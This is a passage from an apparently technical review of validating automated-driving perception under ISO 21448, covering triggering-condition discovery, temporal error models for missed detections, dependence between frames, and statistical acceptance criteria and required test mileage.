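Missing entries are hard to notice in a list, so engineers organise the possible surroundings into a fixed scheme and go through it part by part. Conrad and Schildbach use a layered model from another ISO standard. Its lower layers cover the road's geometry, its signs and temporary changes such as roadworks, and the layers above cover traffic, animals, dropped cargo and weather. An ontology also records how these things relate, for example that rain wets a road and that a pedestrian can stand on a crossing. A computer can then generate combinations of conditions and reject impossible ones.

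Becker and colleagues built a scheme of 210 scenario variables. Of these, 31 describe lasting features of a region's roads, such as the road class, and 45 describe local features, such as bends and bridges. Another 84 describe temporary conditions of normal driving, including rain, and 50 describe unusual events, such as a pedestrian darting into the road. The researchers intended the scheme as an aid to brainstorming and said it was incomplete.

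No team can test every combination of the 210 variables. If each is either present or absent, they form 21,945 pairs, about 1.5 million groups of three and about 79 million groups of four. At one simulated test a minute, the groups of three would take almost three years and the groups of four about 150 years. Many of these combinations are impossible; for example, a road cannot be both an interstate and a local street. But real conditions also vary in degree, which adds far more cases than the impossible combinations remove.

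Test engineers often settle for covering every pair of settings rather than every full combination. If a team considers eight factors, such as light, weather and the pedestrian's clothing, with five settings each, there are 390,625 full combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair. However, any three of the factors have 125 combinations of settings, and 40 tests can include at most 40 of them. The tests could easily fail to trigger a missed detection that requires low sun, a dark coat and a wet road together.

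A scheme also contains only what people put into it. Adee gives the example of delivery robots, which are slowly becoming part of street traffic. An ontology written before they appeared would not include them, so a program using it would generate thousands of scenarios without a delivery robot.

### The physics of each sensor

Knowing how a sensor works helps a team decide which combinations to examine. A camera needs contrast, so low sun, darkness, fog and a pale barrier against a pale road could all trigger failures. Radar works in the dark, but a film of water on its cover can weaken or block the signal. Becker and colleagues also say that radar may miss thin objects such as motorcycles and bicycles, and may fail to separate two vehicles moving close together at the same speed.

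Geometry can also contribute to perception failures, because long-range radar generally has a narrow field of view. In an example from Conrad and Schildbach, a car with such a radar follows a bend and detects a slower vehicle ahead too late to avoid hitting it. The triggering condition is the combination of the bend and the slower vehicle, since neither would cause the collision alone.

Some conditions are less obvious. The 2019 specification mentions heavy woollen coats, which can affect ultrasonic sensors. ISO adds the optical properties of the windscreen and vibration from how a sensor is mounted. A camera supplier that doesn't know which windscreen a car will have can document the conditions it has found and its assumptions about the vehicle. The car maker must then check that those assumptions hold.

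Physical analysis can predict triggering conditions before anyone has collected any recordings, but it is less able to predict what the software will do with a good signal. In the Tempe crash, the sensors produced data on Elaine Herzberg for more than five seconds, and the software still did not classify her consistently.

### Mining recorded failures

Recordings from test drives can reveal conditions that people did not identify through expert judgment or physics. But a fleet records far more scenes than people can review. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) developed a way to select which scenes experts should review. They tried it on a neural network that detects vehicles using four lidar sensors on a car's roof.

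The analysis started with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. This network models the scene and is separate from the neural network that detects vehicles. Experts chose its seven variables and drew the arrows. Weather affects the road's condition and the light, which both affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion (another object hides part of the vehicle) and truncation (part of the vehicle is outside the field of view) affect whether the detector misses the vehicle.

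Adee and colleagues derived the probabilities from recordings labelled with each vehicle's true position. They counted a vehicle as missed if no detection matched it. They randomly assigned 80 per cent of the data to training and 20 per cent to testing, then calculated each probability as a proportion. If the training data contained 200 largely hidden vehicles with no truncation or reflection, and the detector missed 30 of them, the table would give a miss probability of 0.15 under those conditions.

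They next used a hypothesis test to find outcomes that the scene model makes improbable. For each vehicle in the test data, they looked up the probability of the actual outcome, either a miss or a detection. They then calculated the p-value, which is the share of outcomes in the training data that were equally improbable or more so, and treated an outcome as rare if this was at most 5 per cent. Because many outcomes have identical probabilities, they worked with a range of p-values and could count an outcome as partly rare.

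The test flagged a scene if more than 5 per cent of its vehicles had rare outcomes. In a scene with 40 vehicles, for example, the count of rare outcomes had to exceed two. In a scene with fewer than 20, one clearly rare outcome was enough. On average, the test flagged 3.68 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine.

Experts then reviewed the flagged scenes. They examined 62 scenes for missed vehicles and named a possible new triggering condition in 33 of them. They mentioned traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, the vehicle's activity (such as parked or moving) 11 times, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. They also found eight labelling errors, which are defects in the test data rather than conditions on the road.

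Finally, Adee and colleagues added some of the proposed conditions to the scene model, recalculated its tables and repeated the test. If a condition helps explain the surprising outcomes, the number of flagged scenes should fall. They also removed truncation to check whether the experts had been right to include it.

| Change to the scene model | Outcome it should explain | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
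|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Missed vehicles | −24.52% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.50% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflection | +7.82% | Rejected |
| Add highway or urban setting | Missed vehicles | −4.20% | Inconclusive |
| Add vehicle activity | Missed vehicles | +29.02% | Rejected |
| Remove truncation | Missed vehicles | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

Traffic density is a plausible discovery, since vehicles hide one another in dense traffic. The results suggest that density also affects the detector in some other way. The rejection of vehicle activity is just as useful, because it shows that the retest can correct expert opinion as well as confirm it. The experts had proposed vehicle activity 11 times, but the data did not support it.

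The evidence is still limited. The data came almost entirely from European highways, with 199,645 highway points and only 863 urban ones, which explains the inconclusive result for the setting. Elsewhere the paper gives the size of the data as about 20,000 instances, without explaining the difference. The retest drew on the same body of recordings that had suggested traffic density, so new recordings would be a stronger test. Adee and colleagues also acknowledge that an unlisted third factor could explain the apparent effect of density.

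The method works best if the training data contain none of the rare scenes, because otherwise the failures are counted in the probability tables and look less surprising than they should. A random split of the data cannot ensure this. The retest also needs labels for every proposed condition, and the team had none for construction sites or cars on trailers. No analysis of recordings can reveal a condition that the test cars never encountered.

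### Injecting degraded sensor data

Engineers can simulate missing conditions by altering sensor data before it reaches the perception software. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024) translated general weaknesses, such as shorter range or lower accuracy, into changes to lidar data. They deleted all points beyond a chosen distance to shorten the range and added noise to reduce accuracy. Other changes in their scheme imitate a misaligned sensor or stray reflections.

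In their test scenario, the vehicle travelled towards an obstacle at up to 80 km/h. With lidar visibility cut to 80, 60 or 45 metres, they recorded no hazardous behaviour or collisions. At 30 metres, both occurred at a rate of 0.66, and at 20 metres and below, both occurred every time. At noise densities of 0.75 per cent and above, the vehicle always behaved hazardously, but it collided only at the highest density, 5.97 per cent.

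With injection, the team first finds out how much degradation the car can tolerate, then looks for road conditions that could exceed that limit. The usual search works in the opposite direction, starting with a condition such as heavy snow and testing its effect on the car. For the car in this example, anything that cuts lidar visibility from 45 to 30 metres deserves investigation, whether it is fog, spray or dirt on the sensor cover. The exact limit applies only to this vehicle, speed and scenario.

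The main difficulty is making the altered data realistic. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues cite a definition of heavy snow that limits visibility to 500 metres. Deleting lidar points beyond that distance would have changed nothing in their test, but real snowflakes also reflect laser light and create false points close to the car. They also warn that a simulated condition must affect the camera, radar and lidar at the same time and with equal fidelity. If a test degrades only the lidar data, the other sensors perform unrealistically well.

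### Why a named condition predicts failure only statistically

Engineers describe conditions in words such as "glare", "rain" and "dense traffic", but a neural network calculates its scores from millions of brightness values or distance measurements. The word "glare" covers an enormous number of different images. In the low-sun example, the detector gave the woman a score of 0.2. If her coat had been darker or she had stood half a metre to the left, the score might have been 0.6, and the car would have braked in time. Both images show a pedestrian in glare, and there may be no everyday category that separates the one the network gets right from the one it gets wrong.

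Adee makes the same point about bright light, which may cause a miss on one occasion but not another, and also notes that neural networks can give irregular results after small changes to their input. Patel and colleagues distinguish this lack of robustness, or inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs, from a lack of generalisation, or unpredictable reactions to something new. A list of named conditions is more useful for finding new things than for finding inconsistencies among familiar ones.

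The detector is deterministic, so the uncertainty comes from the description, which leaves out details that affect the result. A team could make the description more precise by recording the pedestrian's clothing, position and background, but each group would soon have too little data. If 100 recordings of pedestrians in glare include 20 misses, dividing them by five coat colours and four positions leaves an average of five recordings and one miss per group, which is too few to estimate a reliable miss rate.

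The 29 flagged scenes in which Adee and colleagues' experts found no new condition may be examples of this problem. They classified these scenes as acceptable random occurrences, but cautioned that a triggering condition could still be present. The experiment cannot show whether each scene was a statistical fluke, of the kind any test at the 5 per cent level will produce, or contained a pattern that affected the network but had no name.

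Such a pattern might still satisfy ISO's definition of a triggering condition. But an engineer cannot write it into an operational design domain or ask a test driver to look for it, so named conditions remain necessary. Even if "low sun" explains only some of the misses, a car maker can collect more images taken against a low sun or keep the car off the road at that hour.

A single successful test does not rule out a triggering condition. If a detector misses one pedestrian in five in glare, one test has an 80 per cent chance of finding no miss, and three independent tests still have about a 50 per cent chance. The team would need 14 independent tests to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The tests would have to vary the pedestrian, the background and the angle of the sun, because repeating the same image would reveal nothing new.

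## Working out which detection errors are dangerous

A search for triggering conditions gives engineers a list of circumstances in which a detector tends to err. They then have to work out which of its errors could make the car behave dangerously. In the low-sun example, the detector missed the woman in about 69 images in a row, during the 2.3 seconds the car took to close from 40 metres to eight. If the detector had missed her in only one of those images, the car would have travelled an extra half metre before braking and stopped well short of her.

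### Why a benchmark score is not a risk figure

Benchmarks usually count errors one image at a time. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, report that their detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, before they added a monitor to reject doubtful images. That figure doesn't show how many pedestrians a car with the same detector would hit, because some people in photographs are far away or mostly hidden, and a car takes many images of each person it approaches.

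A score can also understate the danger. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 per cent of vehicles, counted over all frames. One misses every vehicle in one frame out of a hundred. The other detects 99 out of 100 vehicles in every frame but never detects the last one, perhaps an oddly shaped trailer. The two detectors get the same score, but only the second would let the car drive into the trailer.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Duration also matters for false detections. According to *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which uses recordings of German motorway traffic, a false detection has noticeable consequences only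 if it lasts more than a second and causes sustained emergency braking.

An error's position matters as well as its duration. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) assesses the risk that a vehicle will hit a stopped car by counting only the detector's misses of the vehicle directly ahead. Missing a car far off to the side would lower the detector's benchmark score but would not affect braking.

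### Adding time to the chain of cause and effect

ISO's chain from functional insufficiency to harm does not specify how long an error must last. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) adds this with STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model. Its basic unit is the error sequence, a series of errors that an element produces over time. An error sequence is hazardous if it makes the vehicle behave hazardously.

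A hazardous error pattern describes a class of these sequences, such as "the detector misses the obstacle for at least two seconds in total during the approach". One long gap or several short ones can fit that description. A hazardous behaviour pattern is the vehicle-level equivalent. It specifies how far and for how long the vehicle departs from what it should do.

STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by what they affect. The colour of a stopped car affects only the camera image, road friction affects only the outcome if the approaching car fails to brake, and the stopped car's presence in the lane affects both. Engineers can therefore calculate how severe the outcome of an interruption in braking would be before they know anything about the detector. They need to consider colour and fog only when they estimate how often the detector will err.

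### Braking for a stopped vehicle

MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) is the method that accompanies STEAM. Czarnecki and Kuwajima demonstrate it on a car approaching a stopped vehicle.

They start with a model of correct braking. The car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the stopped vehicle is 117.5 metres ahead. Braking gently at 1 m/s², the car needs 15 seconds and 112.5 metres, so it stops five metres short. At every moment, the planning software calculates the braking it needs from the speed v and the remaining distance d:

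required braking = v² / (2 × (d − 5))

If something delays the car's braking, the required deceleration rises and the car brakes harder, up to its limit of 8 m/s², so a short interruption does no harm.

Next, they inject interruptions into the model. During an interruption, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² if it is below 15 m/s and otherwise holds its speed. In one run, two interruptions totalling four seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem, whose proof the paper omits, that a single interruption can always replace several and produce a faster impact. They can therefore search for the shortest single interruption instead of trying every combination.

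The shortest interruption in detection that can cause contact lasts 1.97 seconds. Solving the model's equations shows that this interruption is most dangerous if it starts late in the approach, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is 8.2 metres from the stopped vehicle. During the interruption, the car speeds up to 4.5 m/s and closes the gap to 1.3 metres. Full braking then brings it to rest just as it touches the vehicle.

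Longer interruptions in detection allow faster impacts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima convert impact speed into the severity classes of ISO 26262, using crash statistics for belted front-seat occupants of the striking car.

| Worst severity possible | Impact speed | Total interruption |
|---|---|---|
| S0 (lowest) | 0 to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 to 2.29 s |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 to 2.76 s |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 to 3.57 s |
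| S3 (highest) | 10.3 to 15 m/s | 3.57 to 7.83 s |

The bands are cautious in one respect, because Czarnecki and Kuwajima assume that a car's speed changes in the crash by the full impact speed. Injury depends on this change, which is only about half the impact speed when two cars of equal mass collide. But the 3.57-second limit looks slightly too long, because with the stated accelerations, an interruption of about 3.37 seconds that begins at 6.9 m/s, 29 metres from the vehicle, already produces an impact at 10.3 m/s.

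The model divides time into 0.1-second steps, so the 15-second approach has 150 steps and 1.97 seconds contains 19 whole steps. If an error interrupts braking in fewer than 19 of the 150 steps, the car cannot hit the stopped vehicle in this model.

In this scenario, weak braking is much less dangerous than no braking. If the car applies only 86 per cent of the required value throughout, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because the required value keeps rising and makes up for most of the shortfall. Even at 50 per cent, it overshoots by less than two metres, well within the five-metre gap. Since the required braking depends on the square of the speed, a car would have to underestimate its own speed by about 29 per cent to halve its braking. Even a speed error that large is harmless here, but losing sight of the vehicle for two seconds may not be.

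### Working back to the detector

Engineers then look for perception errors that could interrupt the braking for this long. They work backwards from the brakes, one part of the software at a time, to find every sequence of input errors that would produce the dangerous output. Computer scientists call this set the weakest precondition.

The planning software receives the tracker's list of objects. In any step where the stopped vehicle is missing from that list, the software treats the road as free and does not brake. An absence in at least 19 of 150 steps could therefore cause a crash.

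The tracker is harder to analyse because it keeps a vehicle on the list through short gaps in detection and drops it only after a fixed number of consecutive misses. An exact description of the dangerous sequences would have to cover every arrangement of gaps, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a broader description. In their model, the tracker can bridge a gap but never creates one, so if the vehicle is absent from the tracker's list in 19 steps, the detector must have missed it at least 19 times.

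This makes the threshold cautious. Fewer than 19 misses cannot cause a crash in the model, but 19 or more may still be harmless. For example, a detector that misses every eighth frame could reach 19 misses in 150, and the tracker would bridge the gaps. The example also leaves out reaction delays and errors in the car's speed and distance measurements, which engineers would have to add before using the threshold for a real car.

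The backward reasoning stops at the detector, because nobody can list all the images that would make a neural network miss a vehicle. Engineers instead use test recordings to estimate how often the detector produces the hazardous pattern. They group the recordings by vehicle type, pose, road layout and weather, and estimate the pattern's probability in each group. They then multiply each probability by how often that group's conditions occur, for example per kilometre, to get a rate for the pattern.

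Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this makes it unnecessary to prove what triggered each miss. To establish a cause, an engineer might need a second image in which only the suspected condition has changed, which may be impossible to create. A miss rate for each group can support a statistical argument without that image. This approach avoids much of the difficulty with names such as "glare", but it requires recordings whose groups represent what the car will encounter and are each large enough to reveal a rare pattern.

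The method also needs an object list or some other intermediate result that people can interpret. Some newer driving systems consist mainly of neural networks that pass each other numbers with no stated meaning. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that engineers cannot reason backward through such a system.

### Testing the threshold in a simulator

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on a complete driving system with a lidar detector, in a detailed simulation of a 2015 Lincoln MKZ. They first adjusted the model to this car's speed, braking and reaction delays. In the adjusted model, the approach lasted 56 frames. The model predicted that seven missed frames would be safe, or 16 if the tracker had already registered the stopped vehicle, because the tracker could then compensate for nine of them.

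They deleted the stopped vehicle from the detector's output for 23 to 27 frames in a row, starting at the moment the model identified as most dangerous, and ran each case 100 times. With 23 missed frames there were no collisions. With 24, the car crashed in 17 per cent of runs, and with 27 it crashed every time.

The model's limit of 16 was therefore on the safe side. Czarnecki and Kuwajima attribute the difference mainly to the model's assumption that the car accelerates as hard as it can whenever braking stops, which the simulated car did not do. Increasing the gap from 23 to 27 frames changed the result from no crashes to certain ones, which confirms that the length of the gap matters greatly.

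They then propose 24 misses in 56 frames as the pattern whose probability engineers should limit. This figure is less well supported than the model's own. With no crashes in 100 runs, the true crash rate at 23 misses could be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The experiment also covered only one driving system and one kind of approach. It tested only consecutive misses, so the claim that scattered misses are no worse depends on the theorem.

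The 500 runs took seven and a half hours on a desktop computer. Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that they would have needed orders of magnitude more runs without using the model to choose when to start the gap.

### How dependence between frames changes the probability

If an engineer calculates the risk from the threshold and the detector's miss rate per frame, the result depends almost entirely on whether one miss makes the next more likely.

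An illustration with invented figures shows how much. Suppose that every missed step interrupts braking, with no tracker to help, and that the detector misses the stopped vehicle in 1 per cent of steps. It then misses an average of 1.5 steps in each approach of 150. If the misses are independent, like throws of a die, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

P(19 or more) = Σ C(150, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 19 to 150

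Here C(150, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of 150. The sum is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, so small that such an event would never occur in a fleet. Now suppose the detector either finds the vehicle in every step or misses it in every step. The miss rate is still 1 per cent, but the probability of 19 or more misses is 10⁻², about six trillion times higher.

Misses can have this effect without lasting the whole approach. Suppose the overall miss rate is still 1 per cent, but each miss has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so that a typical gap lasts half a second. The probability of a gap of at least 19 steps is then about 0.005, half the figure for misses that last the whole approach.

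The average of 1.5 misses would also result if 7.9 per cent of approaches had exactly 19 misses each and the others had none. This is the worst case, and it gives a higher probability than missing the vehicle throughout some approaches. From the 1 per cent rate alone, an assessor can conclude only that the probability lies between zero and 7.9 per cent.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive images are nearly identical and the detector is deterministic. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) similarly argues that an unsafe area that is hard for a robot to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next. But how dependent the errors are varies with the cause. Salay and colleagues suggest that errors from falling rain or snow can be independent from frame to frame, because the drops are always in new places. Errors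 from an unusually reflective car persist because its surface stays the same.

Their own safety case for a stopped car shows how much the assumption can change an estimate. In 1,479 uncrowded lidar frames, the detector missed the vehicle ahead 5.2 per cent of the time, which they raised to 6.7 per cent to allow for sampling error. A crash required at least 14 misses in 55 frames. Treating the misses as independent, they put the probability of a crash at no more than 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. They concede that independence fails for unusual cars, where a detector that misses the car once will probably miss it in every later frame too. If all misses were like this, the probability would be 6.7 per cent, nearly 6,000 times higher.

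Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reused the example with a camera detector and went to the other extreme by counting every missed frame as a crash. They describe this as conservative, although they also state that the tracker loses a vehicle after nine consecutive misses and that a crash takes five more. With their miss rate of about 0.23 per frame and an assumed stopped car every 500 metres, the car would crash roughly every 2.2 kilometres, which is too pessimistic to help anyone decide whether it is safe enough to release.

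The two calculations use different detectors, so their results are not directly comparable. Neither includes a measurement of how long misses last, so an engineer has to choose between a figure that may be far too low and one that is probably far too high.

### Measuring how long misses last

Recent studies come close to supplying this measurement. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a lidar detector on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. In 918 of 6,019 test frames (15.25 per cent), the detector missed at least one road user, or misplaced one by more than three metres, in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car.

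Those frames cannot show how long the misses lasted. The labels record that a frame contained a miss but not which object the detector missed, so two consecutive bad frames could contain one cyclist missed twice or two different people missed once each. The recordings also have labels only every half second, so a dangerous gap of 1.9 seconds would span about four labelled frames, and many short gaps would fall between labels.

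Yatbaz and colleagues offer indirect evidence that detection errors persist from frame to frame. They trained a monitor to recognise bad frames from the detector's internal activity. It predicted a miss half a second ahead about as well as it recognised one in the current frame, scoring 0.697 and 0.692 respectively, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that persistent errors may partly explain this. However, both scores are modest, and a crowded street could also produce a series of unrelated misses.

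Standard recordings also leave some road users unlabelled. *BeyondSight* (2026) points out that nuScenes and similar benchmarks usually stop labelling a road user who is completely hidden or out of sensor range. A pedestrian who walks behind a van is no longer counted, although the car still needs to allow for her. The study adds the missing positions, which raises the number of labelled boxes from 932,000 to 1.33 million. But it reconstructs them by assuming smooth motion, so it does not cover sudden turns behind an obstacle.

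A suitable measure already exists in a neighbouring field. *Following the Flow* (2026), which studies how to detect small objects with event cameras (sensors that register changes in brightness), reports the longest run of consecutive misses for each object as a fraction of the time the object was present. An engineer would need this measure in seconds to compare it with a limit such as 1.97 seconds.

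Methods for using such data also exist. *PEM* (2023) treats detection as a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the detector missed the object at the previous time step. It fits separate probabilities to recordings for each set of external conditions. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates a cautious limit on the probability of a collision during automatic braking. Its detection probabilities depend on the current state of the system, such as the car's distance and speed. If an unusual paint finish causes the misses and the state does not include it, the model cannot account for its effect persisting from one step to the next.

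To estimate the probability of a hazardous pattern, engineers would need recordings of complete approaches at the detector's full frame rate. Each object would need a label giving its true distance in every frame and an identity that stays the same while the object is occluded. The recordings should include both detector and tracker output, so that engineers can see which gaps the tracker bridges. Engineers would also need labels for conditions such as weather and vehicle type, because pooling easy and difficult approaches hides the cases in which misses persist.

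The sample size is then the number of separate approaches. An hour of driving at ten frames a second yields 36,000 frames but perhaps only a few dozen approaches to a stopped vehicle. If engineers recorded 300 independent approaches and found no hazardous pattern in any of them, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such a pattern occurs in fewer than about 1 per cent of approaches.

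## Setting a numerical target and the amount of driving needed to meet it

A bound of 1 per cent on dangerous runs of misses is useful only if someone has decided what rate is good enough. ISO 21448 splits this decision into an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The acceptance criterion is the standard by which a company judges the remaining risk reasonable, for example at most one injury in ten million hours of driving. The validation target is a value engineers use to argue that the car meets the criterion, for example 30 million hours without an injury. Unlike the criterion, the target depends on the test method, so a company that combines road tests with simulation needs a target for each.

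ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the provisional version of the standard, distinguished acceptance criteria from validation targets less clearly than the 2022 text does. Its clause on hazards ended with the choice of a validation target. In the 2022 text, that clause ends with acceptance criteria, and Clause 9 covers validation targets and test methods.

The numerical target applies to what Betschinske and colleagues call macroscopic risk, the average risk that a system poses to society. Microscopic risk is the risk in a single scenario. A car can have a low macroscopic risk and still fail almost every time in one rare situation.

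### Grounds for accepting a risk

ISO names four rationales from which a company may derive its acceptance criterion:

- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): the company reduces the risk until any further reduction would take effort out of proportion to the benefit.
- At least as good as existing systems (often GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*): the new system must be as safe overall as comparable systems already in use.
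- Positive risk balance: the system must prevent more harm than it causes.
- Minimal endogenous mortality: the system may add only a small amount to the lowest natural death rate in the population, which is that of older children.

Each rationale for a numerical target needs different data. A company can look up death rates and crash rates in public statistics, but for a positive risk balance it has to estimate how much harm its own system will prevent. ALARP requires a study of which further safety measures are feasible, so two companies with different budgets could defend different limits.

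ISO also permits other rationales. The only one Betschinske and colleagues found is "effectively no fleet incidents", which Stellet, Ebel and Müller proposed in 2023. Taken literally, this criterion is very strict. A million cars that each drive 9,500 hours accumulate 9.5 billion hours, so even one expected incident across the whole fleet corresponds to a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

An average can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. A car that prevents many rear-end collisions but misses pedestrians in low sun might have a positive balance, even though it exposes those pedestrians to a new risk. ISO therefore also requires, in a passage Putze and colleagues quote, that there be no known scenario "that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". Under this condition, a good average does not excuse the low-sun misses once the company knows about them.

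### How a company can comply without a number

Putze and colleagues examined ISO's binding clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy and found that a company may evaluate all risks qualitatively, without calculating any of them. Binding requirements appear only in the statements of objectives, which are abstract. The four rationales are examples, and a company may replace them with a criterion stated in words.

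The initial evaluation of each hazard is also coarser than the grading in ISO 26262. Engineers ask only whether severity is zero and whether the people involved can generally control the situation; they do not consider exposure. If either answer is yes, they document the evidence and drop the hazard. Otherwise they must set an acceptance criterion.

Putze and colleagues regard this as a step backwards from ISO 26262 and criticise ISO for giving no general reason for it. They also object to the wording, because "controllable in general" allows some probability of harm while "no resulting harm" allows none, and every hazard can by definition lead to some harm. They contrast the standard with civil aviation, where failures with catastrophic consequences must occur less than once in 10⁹ hours.

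Leaving out exposure has the advantage that engineers cannot dismiss a hazard merely because they guess that it is rare. But the scheme does not help them rank the hazards that remain. A fault in behaviour that matters on every commute enters the next stage with the same priority as one that matters once in the life of a car.

A company that chooses a criterion such as "at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour" has much more work to do, because it must quantify, at least by estimate, every step between the perception error and the death.

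### The figure in European law

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. Where the information is available, the manufacturer must take into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful human drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion that the manufacturer "could" consider.

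The figure is therefore optional. The binding requirement is that the overall risk to occupants and other road users must not exceed that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. In guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) call the footnote "merely one example" and confirm that criteria may be qualitative or quantitative. A manufacturer could measure injuries, collisions or impact energy instead of deaths, per kilometre or per trip.

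Ciuffo and colleagues also recommend a threshold specific to the vehicle's use and operational design domain. The 10⁻⁷ figure comes from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars across the EU, so it combines motorways and city centres, and careful and drunk drivers. A slow shuttle on a fixed route could meet that figure and still be more dangerous than the bus it replaces.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking, but left the annex containing the footnote unchanged.

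### Deriving the stopping rule

If a company chooses a limit of 10⁻⁷ harmful events per hour, it needs to know how long its cars must drive without an event before it may claim to meet that limit. Annex C of ISO 21448 includes a formula for this as an optional example.

The formula assumes that events follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is R per hour, the expected number of events in T hours is R × T, and the probability of seeing none is

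P(no events) = e^(−R × T)

A car exactly at the limit could pass the test by luck. The company chooses how small this chance must be. For 95 per cent confidence, it must be at most 5 per cent, so e^(−R × T) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the stopping rule:

required driving = −ln(1 − confidence) / tolerable rate

At 95 per cent confidence, the numerator is about 3.0. With a limit of 10⁻⁷ harmful events per hour, the company must drive 30 million hours without one. A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would take 82 years.

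The 95 per cent means that a car whose event rate is at or above the permitted limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that the car is 95 per cent likely to be safe. Good cars often fail the test. A car with half the permitted rate would average 1.5 events in 30 million hours and pass only 22 per cent of the time. Even a car with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail about one test in four.

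A lower confidence level reduces the driving required, and ISO sets no minimum. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's example uses 67 per cent. They write that raising this to 99 per cent would multiply the driving by 4.6, although the formula gives about 4.2. At 67 per cent, a car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a one-in-three chance of passing, so a pass is weak grounds for releasing a system that could kill someone.

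The company may also decide to allow one event, in which case it needs 4.7 divided by the tolerable rate, or about 47 million hours, but it must decide this before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 30 million hours with no events, sees one, and then extends the test to 47 million. The chance that a car whose true event rate equals the tolerable rate will pass, either at 30 million hours or after the extension, rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Further extensions would raise it again.

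### What the rule takes for granted

The arithmetic is exact, but the result is a bound that depends on assuming a constant rate, representative routes, independent events and unchanged software.

The rate of perception errors varies from hour to hour with conditions such as winter light and heavy traffic. This variation is not a problem if the test routes are representative, meaning that they contain the same mixture of conditions as later use. A fleet that drives only around midday in summer will never encounter a pedestrian against a low sun, so its millions of uneventful hours would provide no evidence about that case.

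Events must also be independent. If dangerous errors occur in groups of ten, each caused by a stretch of glare, an average of 10⁻⁷ errors per hour means only one group in 100 million hours. A car with an error rate exactly at the limit would then have a 74 per cent chance of driving 30 million hours without an event, instead of 5 per cent. Engineers can reduce the problem by counting each group as one event, provided they also define the tolerable rate in groups per hour.

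Finally, the software must stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that testing supports a reliability claim only if the company ran it on the same version of the software. If a detector is retrained after 20 million hours, those hours no longer count. Developers commonly avoid part of this loss by replaying recorded sensor data through the new version. Betschinske and colleagues accept replay where only software has changed and engineers have validated the replay. A new camera, or even a new mounting position, would produce different recordings.

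### The emergency-braking example

Annex C applies these ideas to an emergency braking system that brakes when nothing is in the way, which could cause a collision from behind. ISO uses the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions as a benchmark, and the system must not brake without reason more often than that. The annex gives no rationale, but Betschinske and colleagues interpret the benchmark as a positive risk balance, since the system exists to prevent rear-end collisions and so should not cause more than it could prevent.

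The first step is to divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by that year's number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 60,000 collisions, human drivers average ten million kilometres between collisions. ISO suggests using the upper estimate of the distance and the lower estimate of the number of collisions, which gives the strictest benchmark. A further factor corrects for collisions in which the driver in front had good reason to brake.

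The company then applies a safety factor of at least 1. With a factor of 2, the system may brake without reason at most once in 20 million kilometres. To show this under the stopping rule, the system must drive 22 million kilometres without an unwarranted intervention for 67 per cent confidence, 60 million for 95 per cent and 92 million for 99 per cent.

The benchmark is too strict because most unwarranted braking does not cause a crash, since often nobody is close behind. It is also too lenient because it compares an emergency braking system with all rear-end collisions, which credits the system with preventing some that it cannot prevent. Betschinske and colleagues suggest another correction factor for this.

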